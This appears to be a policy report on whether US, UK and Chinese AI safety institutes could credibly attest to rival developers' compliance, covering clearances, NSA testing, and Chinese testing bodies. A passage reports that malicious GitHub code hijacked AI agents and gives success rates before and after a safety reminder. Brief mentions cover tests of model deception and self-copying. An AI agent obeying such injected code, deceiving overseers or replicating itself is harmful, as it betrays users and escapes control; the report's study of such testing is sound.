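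Reuters reported on October 12 that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on November 8, two anonymous former government officials said that CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The two accounts leave the formal position unclear, but in both, the center's leaders were starting to answer to the president's staff.

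Neither report gives evidence that anyone changed a finding. Critics interviewed by the Associated Press worried, among other things, that officials might soften results to please the technology industry. CAISSI could already show its independence by assessing the promises in a voluntary safety pact. In September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under the pact, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

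### What silence is worth

Of all these events, the publication pause does the most damage to CAISSI as an attestor, because it makes silence uninformative. Suppose a Chinese company thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its American rival broke the hacking promise. The attestor catches 90% of breaches, publishes every one it catches and never makes a false accusation. If a year passes without an adverse finding, the chance of a hidden breach is

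$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2\%$$

Now suppose officials block three out of four adverse findings. The public then hears about only 22.5% of breaches, and the same year of silence gives

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.775}{0.2 \times 0.775 + 0.8} \approx 16\%$$

The Chinese company has learned almost nothing, even though the examiners were as skilled and honest as before. The numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on them. Officials don't have to block findings often, either. If the relying party just believes that they would block a finding, it will give less weight to the absence of reported problems.

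An attestor can partly fix this by issuing explicit statements on fixed dates. Officials who wanted to hide a breach would then have to order a false favourable finding or explain why no statement had appeared. Either is riskier for them than withholding a report.

### The budget and the bill in Congress

CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets, and must test systems that cost billions of dollars to train. It also exists at the Commerce Secretary's discretion. Secretary Lutnick renamed it and gave it new tasks by announcement, and a successor could do the same.

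A bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would establish the center in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but the full House and the Senate had yet to vote on it. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, though Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. Obernolte called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it so that the sponsors could settle the figure later.

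The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the American institute a legal foundation, but its terms offer a foreign relying party less reassurance than that suggests. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term and no limit on dismissal, so another director could lose the job as Burns did. The director "may" publish evaluations but has no duty to, so the choice would be the director's, and the director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council. But a director who can be dismissed at any time will hesitate to publish something that the Secretary dislikes. The whole section would expire after five years.

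Other clauses would exclude rival countries from some of the center's work. The center would set up a process for voluntary testing agreements, but only for companies outside a "foreign adversary", a category that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would still evaluate Chinese models, but a Chinese developer would have no procedure for inviting its inspectors in. The director could share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in an adversary country. This clause withholds permission but does not ban contact outright, so diplomats might still be able to take CAISSI's findings to Beijing, though the examiners themselves would have no clear authority to explain their work to Chinese counterparts.

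The bill would strongly protect information that American companies give the center. The center could not publish it without the company's consent, and no government in the United States could use it to regulate the related activity. These terms would encourage laboratories to cooperate, but they would also let a laboratory that had broken a promise keep its own logs out of a public adverse finding. The bill would make the center more durable and give it somewhat more money, but it would also make it harder to use the center to vouch for one rival to another.

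### The British safeguards

UK AISI began without a statute of its own. Kyle promised in November 2024 to turn it into an arm's-length body, which would have given it some independence from ministers, but a year later the government had not introduced the bill. The institute is part of a department, so it answers to the technology secretary, who answers to Parliament. Ministers could narrow its remit, merge it with another body or close it without asking Parliament to change the law.

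General civil service rules give the British institute's staff some protection. The Civil Service Code, which is based on a 2010 act, requires officials to act honestly and impartially and not to mislead ministers, Parliament or others. An official who signed a false attestation on a minister's orders would break the code. The code creates no duty to publish, so withholding a true attestation would be easier. Anyone anywhere, including a Chinese company, can request the institute's documents under the Freedom of Information Act. But the act has exemptions for national security, foreign relations, commercial interests and information that a company gave in confidence, and these cover most of what an attestor would learn.

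Control over publication therefore rests on policy and habit. AISI's record so far is good. It was still publishing unwelcome results about OpenAI's models in December, and it has tested Chinese models too. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were contenders for the strongest hacking ability among open-weight models when they came out. It ran both through its graded hacking tasks and simulated networks, and it planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis. Anyone relying on its reports can at least see that they cover both American and Chinese companies. This record does not bind a future minister, who could order a pause much as American officials did in June.

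The British government also has reasons to go easy on American companies. The department that houses UK AISI is trying to attract AI investment, and it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. The institute's access to unreleased models depends on those companies and on Washington's tolerance, as the interruption in September showed. If the institute softened a finding, it would therefore more likely be because it worried about losing access to the next model than because someone ordered it to change a report. A Chinese party relying on the finding has particular reason to fear this kind of pressure, because it works without an instruction and would leave no document behind.

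### The case for being close to power

Some people welcome CAISI's move towards the White House because, the Associated Press reported, it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument is especially strong for an agreement between governments. The first official AI talks between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, relied on diplomats and national-security staff who lacked technical expertise on advanced models. Asia Society argues that this is why the talks did not continue after the change of president. It wants bodies that can evaluate models and also speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. A testing center inside the White House would be closer to that than an office of NIST.

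A body that speaks for its government can also bind that government. If a technical office assured China that an American laboratory had complied, and the assurance proved false, the president could disown the office. If the White House gave the assurance, it would be responsible for the lie or mistake, and China would remember that in the next negotiation. The White House also has more power to act on an adverse finding because it can put pressure on the company, whereas CAISI alone can only report what it found. These are advantages for a foreign government, but they are worth less to a rival company, which has no later negotiation in which to punish a false assurance.

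The benefits of closeness to the White House had not appeared by late 2026. Kratsios and Cairncross had been helping to manage the center since about April, yet when the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, it did not name CAISI among the agencies involved. The center's budget was still $10 million in November. Closeness also affects only what the government chooses to say. It makes a false assurance more damaging to the White House, but it also makes a true adverse finding more embarrassing to release, since the White House would be admitting to a rival that an American company had cheated. The president's staff would have a reason to suppress that finding and would increasingly be able to do so.

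### Signs of interference

A relying party can't attend the meetings where officials discuss a report, so it has to look for signs of interference from outside. An interruption in reports is the easiest sign to see, provided the institute had a schedule. CAISI had promised no regular dates, and the public learned about the June pause because somebody told The Wall Street Journal. A selective gap is more revealing than a general one, because a shortage of money or staff would slow down all reports, while interference is likely to hold back the reports that would embarrass someone in particular.

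Changes in method take more work to spot. The relying party would have to compare each report with the last and ask about any dropped test, changed threshold or new comparison model. The missing censorship results are an example, and Khanna's letter shows that an attentive reader can catch such a change within weeks. A second institute's results also help. CAISI and UK AISI both measured the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, so anyone can check whether their conclusions agree, and Z.ai or a Chinese laboratory can repeat the tests on the published weights. Joint reports, such as the one on Kimi K3, help less because they give only one set of results. China can't repeat the tests on closed American models, and the British reports may be its only official comparison.

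Changes to official websites and rulebooks can also be traced. The letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website cited an archived copy of the old integrity policy, and a relying party could keep its own copies of an attestor's rules, agreements and methods from the day it accepted the arrangement. Comparing those copies with later versions would reveal a deleted safeguard even if nobody announced the deletion.

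Staff departures are harder to interpret. Two directors left CAISI in four months, but UK AISI has also lost its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and experts often leave public service for better pay. A relying party should look at who, if anyone, forced the person out, whether the post stayed empty, and whether the people who did the testing left soon after a disputed report. Former staff can also reveal problems. The Associated Press learned about CAISI's informal reporting line from two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect colleagues still in government. A careful edit to a single finding might never appear in any public record. A relying party may then be able to learn of it only from a former examiner, who could go to prison for disclosing it if the work was classified.

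## Security clearances and classified testing

A pact about weapons or hacking would need some testing that only examiners with a *security clearance* can do. A clearance is a government's permission, given after vetting, to see classified information. Under its terms, an examiner who discloses secrets risks prison, so cleared examiners can't freely tell a foreign company what the tests found in its own model.

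### What a clearance allows and forbids

The American rules rest on a presidential order, *Access to Classified Information* (1995). To see classified information, a person must pass a background investigation, sign a secrecy agreement, and need the particular information for government work ("need-to-know"). An examiner cleared for Top Secret material may therefore still have no right to read how another agency built a test. Clearance holders must also let investigators look into their finances and foreign travel if suspicion arises, while they have access and for three years afterwards.

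Foreigners can't normally hold an American clearance. If an agency has a compelling reason, it may give a foreign employee with special expertise limited access for one project. According to ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*, this is rare, and the government generally has to show that nobody with a clearance could do the job.

The secrecy agreement is a two-page U.S. government form called the *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. Signers promise never to disclose classified information to anyone unless the government has authorized that person to receive it or the responsible agency has given written permission in advance. The promise covers conversations, unmarked papers and some information that officials are still deciding whether to classify. Signers who are unsure whether something is classified must ask an official before disclosing it. The promise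 has no end date and continues to apply after they leave the job. Signers who break it can lose their clearance or job, or go to prison.

The form does preserve the laws that protect disclosures to Congress and to inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. An examiner who saw officials suppress a classified finding against an American laboratory could therefore report it to Congress or an inspector general, but not to the Chinese company relying on the attestation.

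Britain has several levels of security clearance. According to the government guidance *National security vetting*, a Security Check (SC) gives regular access to Secret material and occasional, supervised access to Top Secret material. Developed Vetting (DV) gives regular access to Top Secret material after a full review of the applicant's finances and interviews with the applicant and referees. Some people need these clearances to handle other countries' secrets. A British finding about a Chinese model might therefore rest partly on American intelligence, which Britain could hardly publish without asking the United States.

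### Who can work at the institutes

Clearance rules at CAISI, the American center, differ from team to team. NIST advertised a cyber post there that was open only to applicants who already held a TS/SCI clearance, which covers Top Secret material and the restricted compartments that protect intelligence sources and methods. NIST also asked for experience in offensive hacking, such as finding flaws and building tools to exploit them. Because people can't get a clearance without a sponsor, CAISI was in effect recruiting those who had already done secret work.

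A NIST job notice for a biologist on the center's chemical and biological security team listed a clearance for compartmented information. But NIST listed no clearance requirement for a specialist who would test biological AI models, so not all of the center's national-security work needs cleared staff. Such posts may still be closed to foreigners. A job board labelled NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* post as being for US citizens only, although the label may be the board's own reading of the rules.

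UK AISI is more open in its hiring. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, and it doesn't require vetting for every role. Its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, which admit Commonwealth citizens and people with settled status in Britain, among others.

The exceptions are in the teams that a pact about weapons or hacking would use most. UK AISI's *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* limited a post on the chemical and biological team to British nationals, who would need SC and perhaps DV. *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* required both SC and DV. Its application form included a question about whether candidates were citizens of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership. A general *Expression of Interest*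 for the same team required DV for every post.

UK AISI's job advert *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* required Security Check (SC) clearance. The cyber team's open call for engineers and security experts, *Expression of Interest*, required only basic checks and left higher clearances to individual posts. Candidates who need a clearance must usually have lived in Britain for years, normally five for SC and up to ten for Developed Vetting (DV). An inspector who arrived from abroad for a three-week test could not meet that condition, whether they came from China or Switzerland.

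### The security agencies beside them

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which the American center still leads. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members included the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Defense Department's representatives included the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's secret systems. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

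The taskforce's members contribute experts and equipment, run joint tests and receive the results. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed among the taskforce's goals distributing findings to national-security agencies "for use in their mission space", which for the NSA includes spying.

The center's agreements with developers allow this cooperation. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, said that developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. A company that gives the American center access to its models may therefore be giving the NSA access too.

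UK AISI's cyber team works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre and the American government. The chemical and biological team expected to work more closely with the security services in the year from August 2026 than ever before. Some people join the institute on secondment from other employers, but its notices don't name those employers.

### How the June 2026 order works

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA the leading role in testing models for hacking ability. The Federal Register's text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) instructed three bodies to design the system within 60 days: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks. The process has four steps:

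1. The agencies build a classified *benchmark*, a standard set of tests, for advanced hacking ability. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA.
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model.
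4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval before release. But Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that although developers can decline to give early access, they can't opt out of the NSA's oversight. The order also doesn't limit the benchmark to American models, so the NSA could run it on any Chinese model with published weights.

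The order does not mention CAISI. It lists the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, among several bodies to be consulted on the design, but not among those the NSA's director must consult on the determination. This gave CAISI little formal say over the government's most important hacking test.

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official said that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). If the American and Chinese developers in the hacking example agreed to use Washington's threshold, they would not know what it was.

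### One agency as standard-setter and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. No expert outside the process can catch a mistake.

Secret thresholds are a greater danger when the parties are rivals. Suppose an American model solves 58 of 100 secret hacking tasks and a Chinese model solves 64, and any model that reaches the threshold is judged dangerous. A threshold of 70 would clear both developers and 55 would condemn both, but 61 would condemn only the Chinese one. If the NSA had published 61 before the tests, the Chinese company could not call the result rigged. If the threshold is secret, the company can't tell whether the agency chose it before or after seeing the scores, and even an honest agency couldn't prove that it chose first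 without revealing some secret information.

The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint some federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These centers are non-profit institutions that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. The federation's candidates include the MITRE National Security Engineering Center and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. The centers already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

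This would help with technical errors and give American developers some protection against careless or arbitrary decisions. It would do much less for a Chinese developer, because the assessors would work under contract to the Pentagon and the benchmark would stay secret. The federation's proposal is meant to make the system credible to Americans, and independence from AI companies is a sensible test for that, but a rival also needs independence from the American government.

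### Evidence and teams closed to foreigners

A developer cannot effectively contest the result of a classified test. Suppose the American center reports, using the NSA's benchmark, that a Chinese model exceeds the agreed hacking level. The developer would want to know which tasks the model solved, how many attempts it had and whether the testers had retrained it. It might have a good defence, for instance that the testers had removed safeguards that nobody else could remove. But the testers could not discuss the evidence without permission, and the developer's engineers could not repeat the test without having seen it.

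Even at American companies, people who build a model but lack clearances may not learn how it scored, according to Hickok (2026) in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. The executive order allows the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so Washington could release a summary to a foreign company, but the company would see only the evidence that American officials had selected.

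The relying party has the same problem when the American center acts as the home institute. A Chinese company would receive a statement that its American rival had stayed below the level, without any evidence. Hickok expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use, and she is thinking mainly of America's allies. An adverse finding about an American company would be easier to believe without evidence, but officials would have the most reason to keep it classified.

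Two governments that distrust each other's tests might form a joint team, in which examiners from each side watch the other's work. Clearance rules keep such a team out of classified testing. The United States makes a limited exception for foreign *employees* with special expertise, but an inspector who reports to Beijing is very unlikely to qualify. Using an inspector from a neutral country wouldn't help, because the rule excludes foreigners in general. Foreign examiners could still take part in unclassified tests, but they would have to leave before the most sensitive work began and trust their hosts' account of it.

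### Findings as intelligence

An examiner checks a developer's safeguards by looking for ways around them, which a spy may also want to know. NIST's cyber notice described the center's work as evidence for federal "defensive and offensive cyber strategies", and the Congressional Research Service says Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to assess how models could serve both kinds of operation. The defensive and offensive uses conflict when the model is Chinese, but they are mostly compatible when it is American, because the government wants American companies to fix their flaws.

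Suppose the American center's examiners find a way to make a Chinese company's coding assistant reveal its users' files. An attestor should report that the safeguard has failed. But if Chinese state bodies use the assistant, the NSA would have a reason to keep the flaw quiet and exploit it. Even a brief adverse finding would prompt the company to look for the problem and fix it. The NSA might therefore prefer a favourable finding, which would mean the US government was misleading any American developer that relied on it.

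Even if a Chinese company doesn't believe this has happened, it has reason to worry because the NSA belongs to TRAINS and the taskforce passes findings to its members for their own missions. Inspectors who visited the company would also learn about its defences, and the company could hardly check a promise to use that knowledge only for attestation.

Events in December 2026 showed how a security agency's interests can affect what developers do and what outsiders hear. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the American center about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, although it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal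 the results. The conversations had begun by the summer and stayed secret for months. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reported that the NSA was also considering tighter restrictions.

The request may have been wise, because encryption protects banks and hospitals as well as governments, and a stolen method for breaking it would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands. A rival's institute might have made the same request of its own companies. But the NSA also has its own interest in codebreaking, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive influenced the request.

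The months of secrecy matter more for attestation than the motive for it. Suppose the American and Chinese developers had promised to tell each other when their models gained a dangerous new ability, with the American center as attestor. By the summer, the center would have known something the promise required the American companies to disclose. It could have told the Chinese side, against the wishes of the intelligence agencies, or stayed silent and left the promise unkept. A favourable finding issued in September would have been false, and the examiners who knew why might have been legally unable to explain.

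The same article also reported that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, a detail that interstice (2026) highlighted when reposting the article on the forum LessWrong. If that is right, the agency has been making important decisions about models under an order that disclaims any power to require approval, and neither the public nor a foreign relying party could see those decisions.

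### The case for cleared examiners

A pact would still need cleared staff. An uncleared tester often can't judge a model's answers about nuclear devices, and publishing the test would show a would-be bomb-maker which steps are hard. Advanced hacking tests raise a similar problem because realistic ones may use flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Hickok, who opposes the June order's secrecy, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also stops developers from training their models to do well, or badly, on the test.

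The best example of classified testing with shareable results is the National Nuclear Security Administration's Top Secret testing of Anthropic's models. A small group of people with clearances did the secret work, which led to a classifier that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from ordinary ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic could share the method openly with other companies, and developers without clearances could use it, because it did not contain the weapons secrets that had informed it.

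A Chinese developer could use it too. China has its own nuclear weapons scientists, who could fill in the secret part from their own knowledge and test whether the resulting classifier worked. They could also question an American model through an ordinary account and judge the answers. In this field, the Chinese government already has much of the expertise that it would otherwise have to trust others for, but it would still lack the special access that Anthropic gave the American agency.

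Sharing a safeguard is easier than attesting to one. A Chinese company can test a shared method itself, but the test won't show whether Anthropic kept the classifier running for every customer last March. An examiner would need Anthropic's deployment records and list of exemptions to confirm that. These are commercial secrets, so the examiner can read them without a security clearance if Anthropic agrees. The same is true of safety test dates and most incident logs.

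Evaluators can also test much of a model's hacking ability without classified material. UK AISI published its results from tests in which OpenAI's models broke into simulated networks. A pact could therefore use unclassified tests for its main hacking threshold and keep classified ones for the few abilities that require them. The relying party could ask the attestor to state which conclusions depend on secret evidence, so that doubts about those conclusions wouldn't extend to the rest.

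An institute would still have ties to intelligence agencies even if it kept classified information out of its reports. An examiner without a clearance may have colleagues who hold one and may work for a center that sends its findings to the NSA. Britain had staff with security clearances examine Huawei's equipment, and Huawei accepted this because it wanted to sell in Britain. A Chinese AI developer with little to sell in the United States would have less reason to accept the same risk from the American center.

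## Which Chinese body could attest

An American developer that wanted an attestation from China would first have to work out which body to ask. CAISI and UK AISI both test models and belong to government departments, but China divides these roles among several bodies. The network that represents the country abroad has no testers, the laboratories with testers can't make companies open their records, and the regulators who can compel companies focus mostly on chatbots' political output.

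### How CnAISDA came about

CnAISDA has eight founding members. Two are universities, Tsinghua and Peking, and one is the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Three are state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The other two are research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology: the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

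*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits a small group of well-connected experts with creating the network. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced the network in Paris, although its website doesn't list her.

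By late 2024, several groups were competing to become China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai had founded institutes, and websites had appeared in the name of a Chinese AI safety institute. With a network, the government didn't have to choose among them. The network also gave China a better claim to a seat at international meetings. DigiChina thought that the lack of a Chinese institute had helped keep the country out of the international network that met in San Francisco.

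A body with that purpose needed respected figures more than testers. Compulsory tests might also have slowed the companies that Beijing was counting on for economic growth. The body's name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its address and phone number were Tsinghua's. The British institute, by comparison, had more than 100 full-time staff. The same researchers' later article in AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, reported no change.

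The network's relationship to the government is equally unclear. Fu said it had government support, but no official had publicly endorsed it when it launched, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI. AI Frontiers reported that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, later confirmed the support. That is still well short of a mandate like the American center's, which received its tasks in a published list from a cabinet secretary. After dozens of interviews and a search through hundreds of Chinese documents, Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government backed CnAISDA.

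Its main reported event of 2026 was a closed-door meeting on evaluation and standards in Shanghai on July 18, during the World AI Conference. More than 70 people attended, including delegates from Britain and the United States and science officials from foreign embassies. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, one of the hosts, described the meeting in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Yao argued that open methods, shared standards and reproducible tests would build trust, and the participants discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "safety capability maturity model". Such models usually grade an organisation's procedures rather than its products, so this may have been the programme item closest to checking a company's conduct.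 The institute reported no agreement and no test results.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

Several members of the network test models, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the most useful work. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered seven dangers, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception, and models that copy themselves to other computers. The laboratory sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. It put no model in the red zone, and it put every model in the green zone for hacking.

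Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the work in February under the same title, testing 13 models (eight Chinese and five American) for five of the seven dangers. The update included no new biological or chemical tests, which a weapons pact would need.

Its hacking test, PACEbench, consists of 32 exercises in four groups. Seventeen exercises have a single computer with a known flaw. Seven spread the targets over several computers, often with safe ones mixed in. In five, the model must break into one machine to reach the next, and in the last three a firewall protects the target. Each model gets five attempts at an exercise. Its total is

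$$\text{score} = 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D$$

where the letters stand for its success rates on the four groups, in that order. Of the ten models that took the test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.335, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 0.280. Alibaba's Qwen3-max was the best Chinese model at 0.190, and xAI's Grok-4 came last at 0.012. No model completed the longest chain of break-ins. Those scores are now out of date as a measure of the best models, since newer OpenAI models had broken into UK AISI's well-defended practice network by December.

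A foreign developer can read all of this in English, including each named model's scores and much of the method, and can find mistakes in it. The results table lists one solved firewall exercise each for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1, but according to the text, no model solved any. If the text is right, MiniMax's total should be about 0.085, not 0.153. An error of that size could put a model on the wrong side of an agreed threshold. But outsiders can catch it only because the laboratory published the formula and its parts, and no one can check the NSA's benchmark in this way.

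The results don't consistently favour either country. American models ranked as the most capable at hacking, but they did better in a test of whether AI agents would use malicious code from GitHub, a site where programmers share software. At first the attack succeeded against every model more than 80% of the time. After Liu and colleagues added a written safety reminder to the agents' instructions, the success rate fell from 95% to 3% for Google's Gemini-3-Pro and from 86% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For ByteDance's Doubao it fell only from 88% to 83%, and for Moonshot's Kimi K2 it barely changed. A state-backed Chinese laboratory thus published embarrassing results for two leading Chinese companies, which it named, alongside better results for their American competitors.

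This is real evidence of independence, but it concerns only models. Liu and colleagues chose models that were already available, so they could not have learned what any company did before release. The laboratory also trains its own large models, which gives it a conflict of interest that neither CAISSI nor UK AISI has. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, see this training as the source of its skill, since people who build such models understand how they fail. But an American company that admitted the laboratory's examiners would be showing its methods to a competitor, and Alibaba might object for the same reason. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory could legally demand an unreleased model from a Chinese company, or that its findings automatically affected a regulator's decision.

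### CAICT and the other members

CAICT comes closer to checking whether companies keep their promises. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT. They promised to fund safety teams, test their models and allow more outside oversight. According to Concordia AI, CAICT then asked them to describe how they were meeting these commitments by March 15, 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and what test data they used.

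An attestor would begin with the same request, but CAICT made it to compile good practice and could not enforce the commitments. DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed them under CnAISDA's name in July 2025. AI Frontiers also reported that no Chinese signatory of the separate commitments from the South Korean summit had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Researchers outside China made that judgement.

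CAICT's tests focus on different risks from the Shanghai laboratory's. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that CAICT's Fangsheng platform checked models for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". The platform apparently also checked whether a model appealed for rights of its own. In July 2025 CAICT released a safety assessment of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI.

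For 2026, CAICT invited Chinese companies to register models for testing in June and July, after which it would issue certificates. A certificate looks more like an attestation than a research paper does. But companies choose which models to register, so they can leave out weak ones. ChinAI also found that most of the results in a November 2025 CAICT report were anonymous. In one entry, harmful answers from a "domestic reasoning large model" tripled under attempts to provoke them. A foreign party relying on CAICT would need to know which model that was.

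Other members would have trouble getting into an American laboratory. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has been on the US Entity List since March 2025, so organisations under American jurisdiction may not trade with it or transfer technology to it, according to AI Frontiers. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, but it is unclear when a conversation about AI counts as a technology transfer. Singapore has no such rule and has worked with the academy on attacking models to find their flaws. The China Center for Information Industry Development offers testing services to the military industry. An American developer would therefore have the same worry about it that a Chinese developer has about the agencies in TRAINS.

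The Institute of Automation has fewer obvious disadvantages. One of its laboratories worked with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which is outside the network, on the set of risk tests presented in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing institute, has warned the UN Security Council that AI could lead to human extinction. Graylin and colleagues describe his group as more interested in defining the gravest risks, and the Shanghai laboratory as more interested in developing ways to measure them.

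### What the regulators can compel

The Cyberspace Administration of China has the power the laboratories lack. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By April 2025, 346 services had filed, according to Compliance Week. The agency can take down services that haven't filed, and it must assess AI companion services once they reach thresholds such as a million registered users, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*.

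The agency could therefore demand evidence from a Chinese company that CAISI could only request from an American one. But the rules exempt research and internal tools, so a company could use a dangerous model privately without an assessment. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) found that no existing rule gave regulators a standard way to block a model before release or decide who could have it. That finding is consistent with compulsory assessments if they control only the public service built on a model. ChinAI, summarising an interview with the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan, reports that the rules don't require regular attack testing of the most advanced models and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

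The assessments also concern a different kind of safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and people close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that in practice it meant security and control of information. A company could pass because its chatbot avoided forbidden political subjects, and an American reader might take the pass to mean that the model couldn't help a hacker. The agency has considered more risks than its tests cover. Under its guidance, official bodies issued a second AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, which Asia Society credits with covering hacking, weapons and loss of human control.

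The industry ministry began building a new benchmark in July 2026. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that it will cover 31 risks and six qualities: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will include attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. None of the six qualities concerns a model's ability to hack or help build a weapon, so the benchmark may not help with the promises that rivals care about most. The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which the ministry leads, runs the project and has invited companies to help design the tests. The centre is not a member of CnAISDA, although two other bodies under the ministry are.

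The security ministries probably have the best hackers. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, also enforces rules on how companies protect their networks, so it may already know how well a Chinese developer guards its weights. The Ministry of State Security is an intelligence service, and asking an American company to admit the ministry's staff would be like asking Alibaba to admit the NSA. In September, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarised an article in which the State Security minister, Chen Yixin, called AI a new strategic battleground among major powers and warned that hostile forces were using it to spread political rumours.

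| Body | What it can test | Whom it answers to | What it can compel | What a foreign developer can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Nothing itself | Unclear, with some government backing | Nothing | Statements and accounts of meetings, in English |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Hacking, deception and other dangerous behaviour in available models | The state, which backs it | Nothing, as far as is known | Detailed reports in English that name the models |
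| CAICT | Harmful content, resistance to attack, coding models | The industry ministry | Nothing, since companies volunteer | Some results in Chinese, mostly anonymous |
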